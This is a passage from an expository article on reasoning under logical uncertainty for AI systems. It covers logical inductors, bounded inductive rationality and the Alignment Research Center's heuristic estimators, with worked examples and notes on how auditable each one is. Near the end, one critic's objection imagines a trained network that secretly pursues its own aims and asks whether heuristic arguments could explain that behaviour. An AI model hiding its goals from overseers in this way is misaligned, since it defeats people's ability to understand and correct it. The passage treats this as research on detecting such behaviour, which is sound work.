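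The agent can still draw every conclusion that follows from what it knows, but the label gets longer with each inference. The student with a hundred steps of a proof on separate slips cannot claim to know the last line without a label that combines the steps. Using labels handles long chains of inference better than restricting worlds does, because it can prevent omniscience without forbidding any single step.

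Such a requirement is also much easier to audit than a limit on steps. The auditor gives the sentence and its justification to a checking program and does not need to know how the system found the answer. A system that guesses the prime factors of a large number can prove its answer by multiplying them. But the system should not claim to know that a chess strategy never loses, because nobody has a proof of this that is short enough to check.

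Artemov and Kuznets's tests cover only what a logic proves outright, and they leave conclusions drawn from assumptions to future work. A developer could still require the system to list its assumptions with the proof. Somebody also has to make sure that the formal sentence means what the user's question meant, because the checker verifies only the formal sentence.

The biggest gap is that many useful answers come without a proof. After ten rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, a system may have good reason for a credence of 0.9997 that a particular 300-digit number is prime, even though it cannot yet prove that the number is prime. Requiring a proof for every confident answer would prevent the system from giving this one, while requiring proofs only for claims of certainty would let it report 0.9997 without having run the test.

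## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Requiring a system to supply proofs doesn't determine how confident it should be in a claim before it has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for these credences, based on a Dutch book argument in which the bettors have limited computing time. The reasoner revises its credences every day without end, and the criterion forbids only mistakes that a bettor could exploit forever.

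### A market in sentences

The reasoner in this model receives theorems from a slow source called a deductive process. Each day the process emits a finite number of sentences and keeps all the earlier ones. On day *n* it might emit every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The process could also be a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a shared database. The reasoner tries to give high credences to theorems long before the process emits them.

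Each day the reasoner sets a price for a share in every sentence, which is a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The price is the reasoner's credence in that sentence, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at that price.

The bettors, called traders, are programs. Each day a trader outputs a rule that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

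A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so its worth is calculated in every row that is still open. These rows are like Pettigrew's, except that they must respect "and", "or" and "not", and a row stays open as long as it agrees with everything the process has emitted. A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited gains at limited risk, meaning that its worth, across all open rows on all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

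A trader can gain even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B, and the prices are 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B. A trader that buys ten shares of each spends $5. Once the process emits "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 in every open row.

### A trader who notices an incompatibility

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0 or 1. Each day the reasoner prices two new sentences, "the program outputs 0 on input *n*" and "the program outputs 1 on input *n*". It has not noticed that the two are incompatible, and it prices each at 60 cents.

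One trader has noticed. It sells a share of each sentence every day and collects $1.20. Three days later the process emits the program's output, and the trader pays $1 and keeps 20 cents. Until then there is an open row in which both sentences are true and the trader owes $2, and another in which both are false and it owes nothing. If the prices never change, the trader's worth develops like this:

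| End of day | Worth in the worst open row | Worth in the best open row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | $1.20 |
| 3 | −$2.40 | $3.60 |
| 15 | $0 | $6 |
| 50 | $7 | $13 |
| 100 | $17 | $23 |

The trader's worth never falls below −$2.40 and grows forever, so the trader exploits the market. Suppose instead that from day 51 the two prices add to $1. The trader stops selling, and after the last three pairs pay out it has made $10. This market may still be a logical inductor, because the criterion permits any finite loss. Hacking's axioms forbid the mistake on the first day, but only if the agent knows that the sentences are incompatible. Under the new criterion, the reasoner may make the mistake on any given day but cannot keep making it forever, even if it didn't know at first that the sentences were incompatible.

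### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. It simulates the traders and sets prices that leave them almost nothing to gain:

1. It lists the traders. No general method can tell which programs are efficient, so the algorithm pairs every program with every suitable time limit and cuts the program off when its time runs out. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and the trader in position *k* starts trading on day *k*.
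2. It caps their losses. Each trader gets one copy with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget in some open row. The trader in the example never risks more than $2.40, so its $3 copy trades exactly as before.
3. It combines them. The algorithm adds up all the orders, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* a weight of 1/2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup>. The combined trader can lose at most $2 in total, and if any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too.
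4. It sets the prices. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the combined trader's new orders gain at most 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars in any row. These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

The last step depends on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous rule for moving points within a solid cube leaves at least one point in place. Here each point is a list of prices, and the rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at $0 and $1. At prices that this rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit.

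The theorem applies only if the trader's orders change continuously with the prices. The trader in the example therefore cannot switch from selling nothing to selling a whole share as soon as the prices add up to more than $1. It could instead sell five shares of each sentence for every dollar above $1, so it would sell half a share of each when the prices add up to $1.10. When the total is below $1, it could buy at the same rate.

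If that were the only trader, any two prices that add up to $1 would be stable, including 90 and 10 cents. But if the program outputs 0 on 70% of inputs, in no pattern that an efficient trader can detect, other traders on the list will profit until the prices are close to 70 and 30 cents.

### Why the traders must be slower than the market

No program can set prices that resist every computable trader. Consider the sentence "on day *n*, the price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader with enough time can run the reasoner's program to find the price in advance. It buys if the price will be below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sells otherwise, because the sentence is then false. Either way it makes at least 50 cents, and it can repeat this with a new sentence once the last bet pays out. A logical inductor must therefore do more computing than any trader it resists.

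Some sentences are true exactly when their own price on a given day is below 50 cents. An efficient trader in these sentences has to rely on the posted price, and its orders may change only gradually with that price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 50 cents, getting so close that an efficient trader cannot profit from knowing whether they are above or below it.

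*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil 2026) shows a similar limit in ordinary markets. For any trading program that outputs exact positions, it constructs a computable series of prices on which the program never makes a profit. Suppose a program holds one share for the first period, bets on a fall in the second, and then stops. If the price starts at $100 and goes to $90, $99 and $108.90, the program loses $19. If the price changes at every step, anyone who has the program that generates it can write a trader that profits at every step. The side that can run the other's program before acting has the advantage, and in logical induction that side is the market.

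Although the criterion considers only efficient traders, it still gives some protection against the bettor who secretly multiplies two large primes and offers bets on the last digit of the smaller one. If an efficient program generates a new pair of primes each day, a trader can include the same program and compute the digits, so the market's prices must eventually reflect them. But a bettor who chooses the primes by tossing coins is not one of those traders, because no program produces those choices. That bettor could win every day while the market still satisfies the criterion.

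### What follows from the criterion

Proofs of most of the theorems show that if the prices lacked some desirable feature, an efficient trader could profit from this forever. Let P<sub>n</sub>(φ) be the price of sentence φ on day *n*.

Each price converges to a limit, P<sub>∞</sub>(φ). If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. The limits are also coherent. P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) is 1 if the axioms prove φ and 0 if they refute it. If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are incompatible, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ or ψ) = P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) + P<sub>∞</sub>(ψ).

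A much simpler method could achieve this much, since it could just wait for proofs. The more important results are about what happens before the proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on. Then

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 1,

however long the proofs are. The program has to *state* the theorems quickly, but it need not prove them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's dealings with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many correct formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

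The prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. If an efficient program lists groups of seven sentences, and it is provable from the axioms that exactly three in each group are true, the sum of the seven prices for the *n*th group on day *n* approaches $3 as *n* grows. This holds even if the reasoner cannot yet tell which three are true.

For digits of π, let φ<sub>n</sub> state that a certain digit is 7, at a position that increases so fast with *n* that the reasoner cannot calculate the digit by day *n*. If no efficient method that uses the day and the prices can pick out a series of these positions where 7 is more or less common than usual, then

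P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 0.1.

The theorem assumes this condition on π and does not prove it. If the condition holds, an inductor cannot keep giving credence 0.99 to such claims without good reason, whereas the axioms of Hacking, Pettigrew and Garber all allow an agent to do so.

An inductor is also well calibrated. Of the sentences that it prices at about 80 cents, about 80% are true in the long run, if the proportion of true ones converges. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where it doesn't, in which one unpredictable digit of π determines the truth of ten sentences, the next determines a hundred, the next a thousand, and so on. A credence of 0.5 in each sentence is sensible, but after a group of a billion true sentences the reasoner will look badly calibrated. A tester who scores an AI system on closely related questions could misjudge a system that reasons well for the same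 reason.

If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, then 0 < P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) < 1. The limit cannot be 0 because a trader could exploit a price that fell towards 0 by buying one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 if φ is true.

Conditionalization also works, at least in the long run. Replacing every price P<sub>n</sub>(φ) with the conditional price P<sub>n</sub>(φ | ψ) gives a logical inductor for the old axioms plus ψ. On any particular day, though, the reasoner might price ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first would give a credence in φ given ψ of 1,200%, so the definition caps conditional prices at 100%.

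Finally, an inductor comes to trust its later credences. If *f*(*n*) is a later day that the reasoner can work out in reasonable time, and E<sub>n</sub> is the value it expects on day *n*, then

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) − E<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>*f*(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)) → 0.

A reasoner that expects to be more confident in a claim next month should already be more confident in it today. Roughly, a related theorem implies that if the reasoner supposes it will later give φ a credence above 0.95, its credence in φ on that supposition should be at least 0.95. The exact theorem allows for sentences about the reasoner's own later credences, where trusting those credences in this way would be a mistake.

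### Seventeen requirements and where they came from

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements for good reasoning about logic, most of them from earlier work. They designed their algorithm to meet only two, which are that a program can carry out the method and that nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. Ten of the other requirements follow from these two.

| Requirement | Who proposed or discussed it | Does a logical inductor meet it? |
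|---|---|---|
| A program can carry out the method | Good, Hacking, Eells | Yes |
| Credences are coherent in the limit | Gaifman | Yes |
| Credences are roughly coherent before then | Good, Hacking | Eventually |
| Without better information, credences match how often similar claims are true | Savage | Eventually |
| Credences are calibrated | Blaise Pascal | If the proportion of true claims settles |
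| No certainty without proof | Carnap, Gaifman and Snir, Hutter and colleagues | In the limit |
| Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list has some credence | Demski | In the limit |
| Predictions are about as good as those of an ideal method that considers every program that might have produced the data | Ray Solomonoff | In the limit |
| Conditional credences roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Good, Glymour | Eventually |
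| The reasoner knows its own credences | Hintikka | Eventually |
| The reasoner trusts its later credences | David Hilbert | Eventually |
| Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Hacking, Eells | Against efficient traders |
| Checking more and more instances brings credence in a general claim up to 1 | Gaifman | No |
| The method is fast enough to use | Scott Aaronson, Herbert Simon | No |
| The method works on what a decision requires | Savage | No |
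| The reasoner answers sensibly when asked what would follow from something impossible | Bjerring and others | Unclear |
| Old evidence can support a new theory | Glymour, Garber, Jeffrey | Unclear |

No method could meet every requirement, because Gaifman's requirement about instances conflicts with coherence and computability. Still, many separately proposed requirements follow from one condition about betting, which is strong evidence for the criterion. But most of them hold only eventually or in the limit, and that is a serious weakness in a specification.

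### How late is eventually?

The theorems guarantee that for any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices stay within it, but they don't specify the day. For individual sentences, no program could calculate that day in general, because it could then compute the limits of the prices, and no program can compute coherent credences over all the sentences of arithmetic.

The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds prices by searching through the possibilities. Ten sentences priced in whole cents have about 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of prices, and the algorithm may have to check each one against 1,024 rows. Whole cents soon become too coarse, since by day 20 the prices must keep the combined trader's gain below a ten-thousandth of a cent. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The research agenda *AI Research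 Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task will take.

For an auditor, the most damaging result is a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, an inductor with every price set to zero on day 23 is still an inductor. The main reason is that a trader can win only a finite amount in a finite number of days, and the criterion rules out only unlimited winnings.

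No finite record of a system's credences can show whether it satisfies the logical induction criterion. A system could spend a million days giving credence 0.99 to the claim that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is 7, and credence 0 to "1 + 1 = 2", and still satisfy the criterion if it behaved like an inductor from then on. A system with a perfect record so far might violate the criterion by starting to lose money to some trader tomorrow and never stopping.

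An auditor could still read the source code and confirm that it carries out the algorithm. Auditors can't do this for most current AI systems. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, that even the engineers who design these systems often cannot understand how the systems think, except by reading the text they write as they reason.

A developer could replace the criterion with a finite test, such as requiring that none of 1,000 listed traders win more than $100 from the system within a year. An auditor could check this. In the toy market, one trader makes 20 cents a day from the incompatibility in a single pair of sentences, and the test would catch this once the system priced many such pairs. But the theorems would no longer apply, because they depend on every efficient trader having unlimited time to find a mistake.

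### Deciding what to think about

The algorithm's prices improve as the deductive process emits theorems and more traders join, regardless of what the user wants to know. In the discussion under Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield argues that this leaves out how mathematicians reach a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, which he considers one of the most interesting parts of the subject. Mathematicians often rely on an analogy with something already proved.

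Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the developers of logical induction, replies that an inductor does detect some analogies. Suppose an efficient program lists pairs of difficult sentences, one from each of two areas of mathematics, and the two sentences in a pair usually turn out both true or both false. The inductor's prices for the two sentences will eventually match, except where it has found a better way to predict them. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubts that many real analogies take the form of such pairs. That seems right, and even when analogies do take this form, the inductor needs a long series of examples, whereas a mathematician may have only one or two.

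### Scoring a method on a class of problems

Other theories also judge a reasoner on many questions instead of one. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie 2017) starts from fair bets but allows them only on problems that some program can settle. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, a bet on it has no outcome. Logical induction avoids this difficulty by valuing shares in the truth-table rows that are still open, but this leaves unclear when a share in such a sentence would pay out.

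MacFie also argues that it makes no sense to assess a method on a single question, because the best program for the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π is one that already contains the answer. One should instead choose a class of questions, a time limit, and a distribution for how likely each question is to come up. The best method is the one with the lowest expected penalty among those that finish in time. Suppose 30% of the formulas a system receives can be made true, and it has no way to tell which. With squared error as the penalty, a credence of 0.3 in each has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5.

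An auditor can estimate this score from a few thousand questions, which is a great advantage over logical induction. But someone has to choose the class of problems and the distribution, and the right credence depends on that choice. Without a distribution, the auditor would have to judge methods by their worst case, and answering 0.5 to everything would then be best unless the system could solve every problem in the class.

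MacFie also considers an efficient program that sets prices on whether logical formulas can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem. Unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions, some efficient trader can win more than a fixed amount infinitely often. Here too, a trader with only as much computing power as the program can exploit its prices.

### From credences to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply similar ideas to decisions. An agent that takes credences from a logical inductor and chooses whatever has the highest expected value can keep a false belief indefinitely, because it sees only the results of the options it takes. If it wrongly believes that some option would be a disaster, it never takes that option and never finds out. Occasional random choices would fix this, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not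 think rationality should require them.

Their agent makes a choice in each round and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory imposes two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it actually receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises.

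Suppose that in each round the agent can take either 40 cents or a bet that pays $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. A hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the agent estimates its reward at only 40 cents, it has to test the hypothesis. As long as the digits look random to the agent, the tests pay 50 cents on average, so it has no grounds to reject the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to at least 49 cents. Its average reward must then also be at least 49 cents, so it must take the bet at least nine times in ten. Another hypothesis might promise 90 cents for the same bet. After 100 tests, the rewards would be about $40 less than promised, and the agent could reject the hypothesis while still testing it occasionally.

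Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among its hypotheses in every round. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised, and keeps the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is necessary.

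In the long run, the agent does at least as well on average as any option with a guaranteed payoff that it could efficiently identify, so nobody can keep taking money from it indefinitely. The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on predictions of the agent. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing if it chooses the second. A logically omniscient agent that always took the better option would contradict itself, because it would know its choice in advance and have a reason to change it. The agent in this theory learns to take the 50 cents almost every time.

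Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their requirement could also imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. It has the same weakness for an auditor, since it allows any behaviour over a finite number of rounds. They accept this limit and argue that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet on a particular conjecture.

### Recent uses and alternatives

Levine presents logical induction as one way for AI agents to deal with programs they have not met before. In some theories of cooperation between programs, an agent reads the other program's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. Such an agent may not find a proof in time, whereas an inductor could give a credence before any proof was available and update it as more theorems were proved. But the agent has to act on the credence it has when it meets the program, and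 the theorems about logical induction guarantee nothing about the credence at that point.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a different approach to agents that must predict one another. It defines an ideal predictor that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what the predictor itself would compute. The predictor's output depends on the oracle's answers, and those answers must match the predictor's output. A fixed-point argument shows that a matching pair exists. A similar argument gives a logical inductor its prices, but Garrabrant and colleagues also supply a program that finds them, whereas the proof that an oracle exists does not give developers a program to run.

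## Heuristic estimators: revising an estimate with each argument

A logical inductor relies on a method of prediction only after the method has done well many times, whereas a mathematician who reads a good argument for a conjecture usually becomes more confident straight away. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wants a program that responds to arguments as the mathematician does. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call such a program a heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.

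The program would work somewhat like a proof checker, but it would take a quantity and a list of arguments and return a best guess of the quantity's value. If the quantity is the truth of a sentence, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false, the guess can serve as a credence. The program would not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guesses would depend on the arguments that people or other programs supply.

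### Unrelated until an argument shows otherwise

The guesses start from the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how A and B are related, the estimated probability of both is the product of their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues take the principle from the mathematician Terence Tao, who described it in 2012.

For example, about one in 690 numbers of 300 digits is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both are true for about one number in 476,000. But a prime of this size is odd, so *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known relations partly cancel this doubling, and the net effect is a rise of about 32%, to one in 360,000. The estimate for *x* and *x* + 1 also starts at one in 476,000, but it falls to zero once someone notices that one of them must be even.

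Christiano and colleagues also estimate the chance that *a*<sup>4</sup> + *b*<sup>4</sup> = *c*<sup>4</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers, as if nobody had settled the question:

| Argument added | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the presumption of independence | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with *a* = 6 and *b* no larger | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another, so only solutions without a common factor count | 1.4% |
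| Sums of two fourth powers and single fourth powers both cluster at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of further cases lowers the estimate to about 0.01%. There are in fact no solutions, so two of these valid arguments moved the estimate the wrong way.

For cubes, the first estimate is a 100% chance of a solution, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which had about a 5% chance under that estimate. The search fails because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the estimate from 100% to zero.

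Christiano and colleagues say that the percentages measure only chance, given the arguments so far, and do not account for the possibility of a new argument. A system that used them as credences for cubes would have bet a great deal on a false claim to win very little. A developer would need a second number for how likely the estimate is to be overturned, which the theory does not supply.

### A circuit with shared inputs

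A small logic circuit shows the method step by step. It has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One part of the circuit, D, is 1 if *a* and *c* differ. The left gate is 1 if D is 1 and at least one of *a* and *b* is 1. The right gate is 1 if D is 1 and at least one of *b* and *c* is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of the two gates is 1.

"At least one of *a* and *b*" has probability 3/4 and D has probability 1/2, so the left gate has an estimated probability of 3/8, and so does the right gate. If the gates are unrelated, the chance that exactly one of them is 1 is 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true share is 2/8, since the circuit outputs 1 only when *a* alone or *c* alone is 1. Christiano and colleagues work through a circuit with the same two figures. The gap closes as one notices how the parts are related:

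| What the argument points out | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 | 0.469 |
| Both gates need D | 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) | 0.188 |
| If *b* is 1, the gates always agree | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 0.125 |
| If D is 1 and *b* is 0, exactly one gate is 1 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 | 0.250 |

The third estimate is further from the truth than the second, although it takes more into account.

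It is easier to try all eight cases when the circuit has three inputs, but nobody can try every case when it has 300. Random trials don't help either if the circuit almost never outputs 1. Distinguishing a probability of 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> from 1 in 2<sup>512</sup> would take about 2<sup>256</sup> trials, but a one-page argument about the circuit's structure might be enough.

Christiano and colleagues also want arguments to count only for what they directly imply. Suppose a sum has a million terms, each with an estimate of 0, and someone calculates a thousand of them and gets 7 every time. A statistician would expect a total of about 7 million. Their estimator would give 7,000, because the calculations establish the values of only a thousand terms. Christiano and colleagues accept that a sensible reasoner needs both statistical and deductive inference, but they set out to formalize only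 the deductive kind. A system that used their estimator alone would ignore very strong evidence, such as the repeated 7s in this example.

### Six properties and no program

Christiano and colleagues ask an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- If there is a proof that a quantity is at least 0, there is a way to give the estimator that proof so that its estimate is never negative, whatever else it receives.
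- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of X × Y is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "relates" in general. The second and third together have much the same effect as Hacking's weakened axioms, except that they depend on the proofs someone has supplied rather than on what the agent knows.

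In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt tracks selected correlations and sets the rest to zero, which can make the estimate of a square negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the correlation between X and Z is set to zero, the estimate of (X − 2Y + Z)<sup>2</sup> is 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. Setting that correlation to 0.81 would raise the estimate to 0.42, but they had no efficient general way to make such corrections.

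Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes a linear programming method for circuits that can satisfy the requirements about sums and proofs exactly. However, uninformative arguments change the method's estimates.

### Errors that the estimator cannot foresee

Bad estimators can still meet these requirements, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) look for another in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

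They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. Calculating the first digit gives 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is 78, the true sum.

Logical inductors come to trust their later credences in the long run, and the principle asks an estimator to do so at every stage. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be part of Π. The requirement, called iterated estimation, is

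G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Given only the first calculation, the estimator estimates that the sum is 90.5 and that its estimate after the second calculation will also be 90.5.

A companion requirement, error orthogonality, says that estimates of other quantities must not help to predict the error either. If Π<sub>1</sub> and Π<sub>2</sub> are parts of Π, then

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π<sub>1</sub>) | Π<sub>2</sub>) = 0.

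If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X.

These are requirements of coherence over time. Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with them. A program could satisfy iterated estimation just by recognising questions about its own later estimates and answering them with its present estimate, even if it handled everything else badly. The requirements are also hard to use in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

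They therefore try a requirement of accuracy. Someone chooses a distribution of problems and a list of simple predictors, and the estimator's actual errors must be uncorrelated with each predictor X:

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0.

Suppose every problem has the form 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are random numbers that average zero. The estimate 3*b* is right on average, but its error is 2*a*, which anyone who knows *a* can predict. The estimate therefore fails the test for the predictor *a*.

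Accuracy is hard to achieve even in simple settings. One of their examples is a sum with a term for every way of dividing a set of variables into pairs. Twenty variables give 654,729,075 terms. If two arguments each add up some of the terms, an accurate way of combining them has to account for the overlap. When each covers 100 terms and they share none, the subtotals should be added. If they share 50, each subtotal should get a weight of 2/3. But calculating the overlap is in general as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem. Sampling gives a good approximation in many cases, though it can take extremely long when two arguments overlap almost completely.

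Their other example is the permanent of a grid of numbers, which is the sum of all the products formed by taking one entry from each row and each column. Three natural estimates of it use the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. The accurate way of averaging them gives a negative answer for a 3 × 3 grid with a single 1 and eight 0s, where the permanent is obviously 0. Multiplying the row estimate by the column estimate and dividing by the grand-total estimate avoids negative answers for grids without negative entries, but is not accurate.

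Their main objection is that someone has to choose the distribution, and they want estimates that depend only on the arguments. They conclude that accuracy cannot replace the two coherence requirements, although they aren't satisfied with those either. The objection seems weaker for a developer, who often knows roughly which questions a system will face. The developer can then measure the system's errors on a sample of those questions, as with MacFie's scores.

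### True arguments chosen to mislead

Heuristic arguments, unlike valid proofs, can move an estimate further from the truth even when each argument is correct, so anyone who selects the arguments can exploit the estimator. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, 50 equal to +1 and 50 equal to −1, and the estimator starts with 0 for each, which gives a correct total of 0. If someone then supplies 50 correct calculations, one for each positive term, the estimate rises to 50. A bettor who did this could then charge the system $50 for a worthless contract that pays the total in dollars.

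Letting an opponent reply does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 terms are +2 and 200 are −1, so the total is again 0. If two debaters take turns, one revealing positive terms and the other negative ones, the estimate after 50 turns each is 100 − 50 = 50, and it keeps rising until the first debater runs out of terms. Christiano and colleagues (2022) discuss both kinds of case and show that for some infinite sums the estimate never settles. Even proven upper and lower bounds on a quantity do not guarantee that the estimate will converge.

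They answer that one should treat the estimate as a reasonable belief only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. Otherwise one also has to consider how the arguments were chosen, which a heuristic estimator can't take into account. They add that the failures seem to be limited to badly behaved quantities, and concede that general failures would put the whole project in doubt.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues mentioned a partial remedy called surprise accounting, which penalizes an argument for each computation it contains. A list of 50 separate calculations would score worse than a short argument that explained the same result. This helps in the search for good arguments, but they say it would not stop a cherry-picked one from skewing the estimate.

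A developer can do more by controlling the selection. If the system itself picked 50 of the 100 terms at random, its estimate would usually be within 10 of the true total. This is the same precaution as choosing one's own bases in the Miller–Rabin test. The precaution is harder to apply to arguments in general, because nobody has a list of all possible arguments to draw from.

### Conjectures about coincidence and sampling

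The programme assumes there is usually an argument to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

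Such a circuit with 30 bits in and 30 bits out has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs look random, about a thousand of those inputs will give outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. The conjecture, stated for circuits of every size, is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short argument for each circuit with this coincidence, but accepts none for at least 99% of random circuits. Because the program may accept arguments for a few circuits without the coincidence, the arguments don't have to be proofs.

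According to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Center's confidence in its research plan depends partly on this conjecture. Soon afterwards, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) showed that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture. Neither post proves or refutes it. A refutation would be a major result because it would have to show that some circuits with the coincidence have no short proof that they have it.

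Two conjectures from 2024, however, state that no efficient method can combine arguments about the sum over pairings with perfect accuracy. Christiano and colleagues proved this only for methods that take a weighted sum of the two estimates, and only under the usual assumption that such counting problems have no fast solution.

Since 2025 the group has concentrated on the more practical goal of predicting how a neural network behaves at least as well as one could by running it on random inputs. Random sampling needs about a million runs to find a failure that happens once in a million. Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that estimating from a network's structure can always match or beat any other method. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) establishes an important case, with a method for wide, simple networks with random weights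 that is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments.

These networks are untrained. One would expect a presumption of independence to work best with random weights, since training creates relations between the parts. The general conjecture is therefore still open for trained networks, where it matters most. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, as summarised by PulseAugur, describes a plan to watch for structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator as advice.

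Critics have doubted that anyone can find the right arguments about a trained network. One objection in the discussion of David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* concerns a network that secretly pursues its own aims. The method would have to explain this behaviour, which doesn't improve the network's measured performance, without wasting effort on countless other irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers than a year before. Another outspoken critic partly recanted in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* after spending about three months at the Center.

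### Inspecting the arguments

Christiano and colleagues want to use heuristic arguments to understand neural networks, and do not expect these arguments to describe how networks reason. A developer could still use the properties of these arguments as requirements for a system that reports estimates with its reasons.

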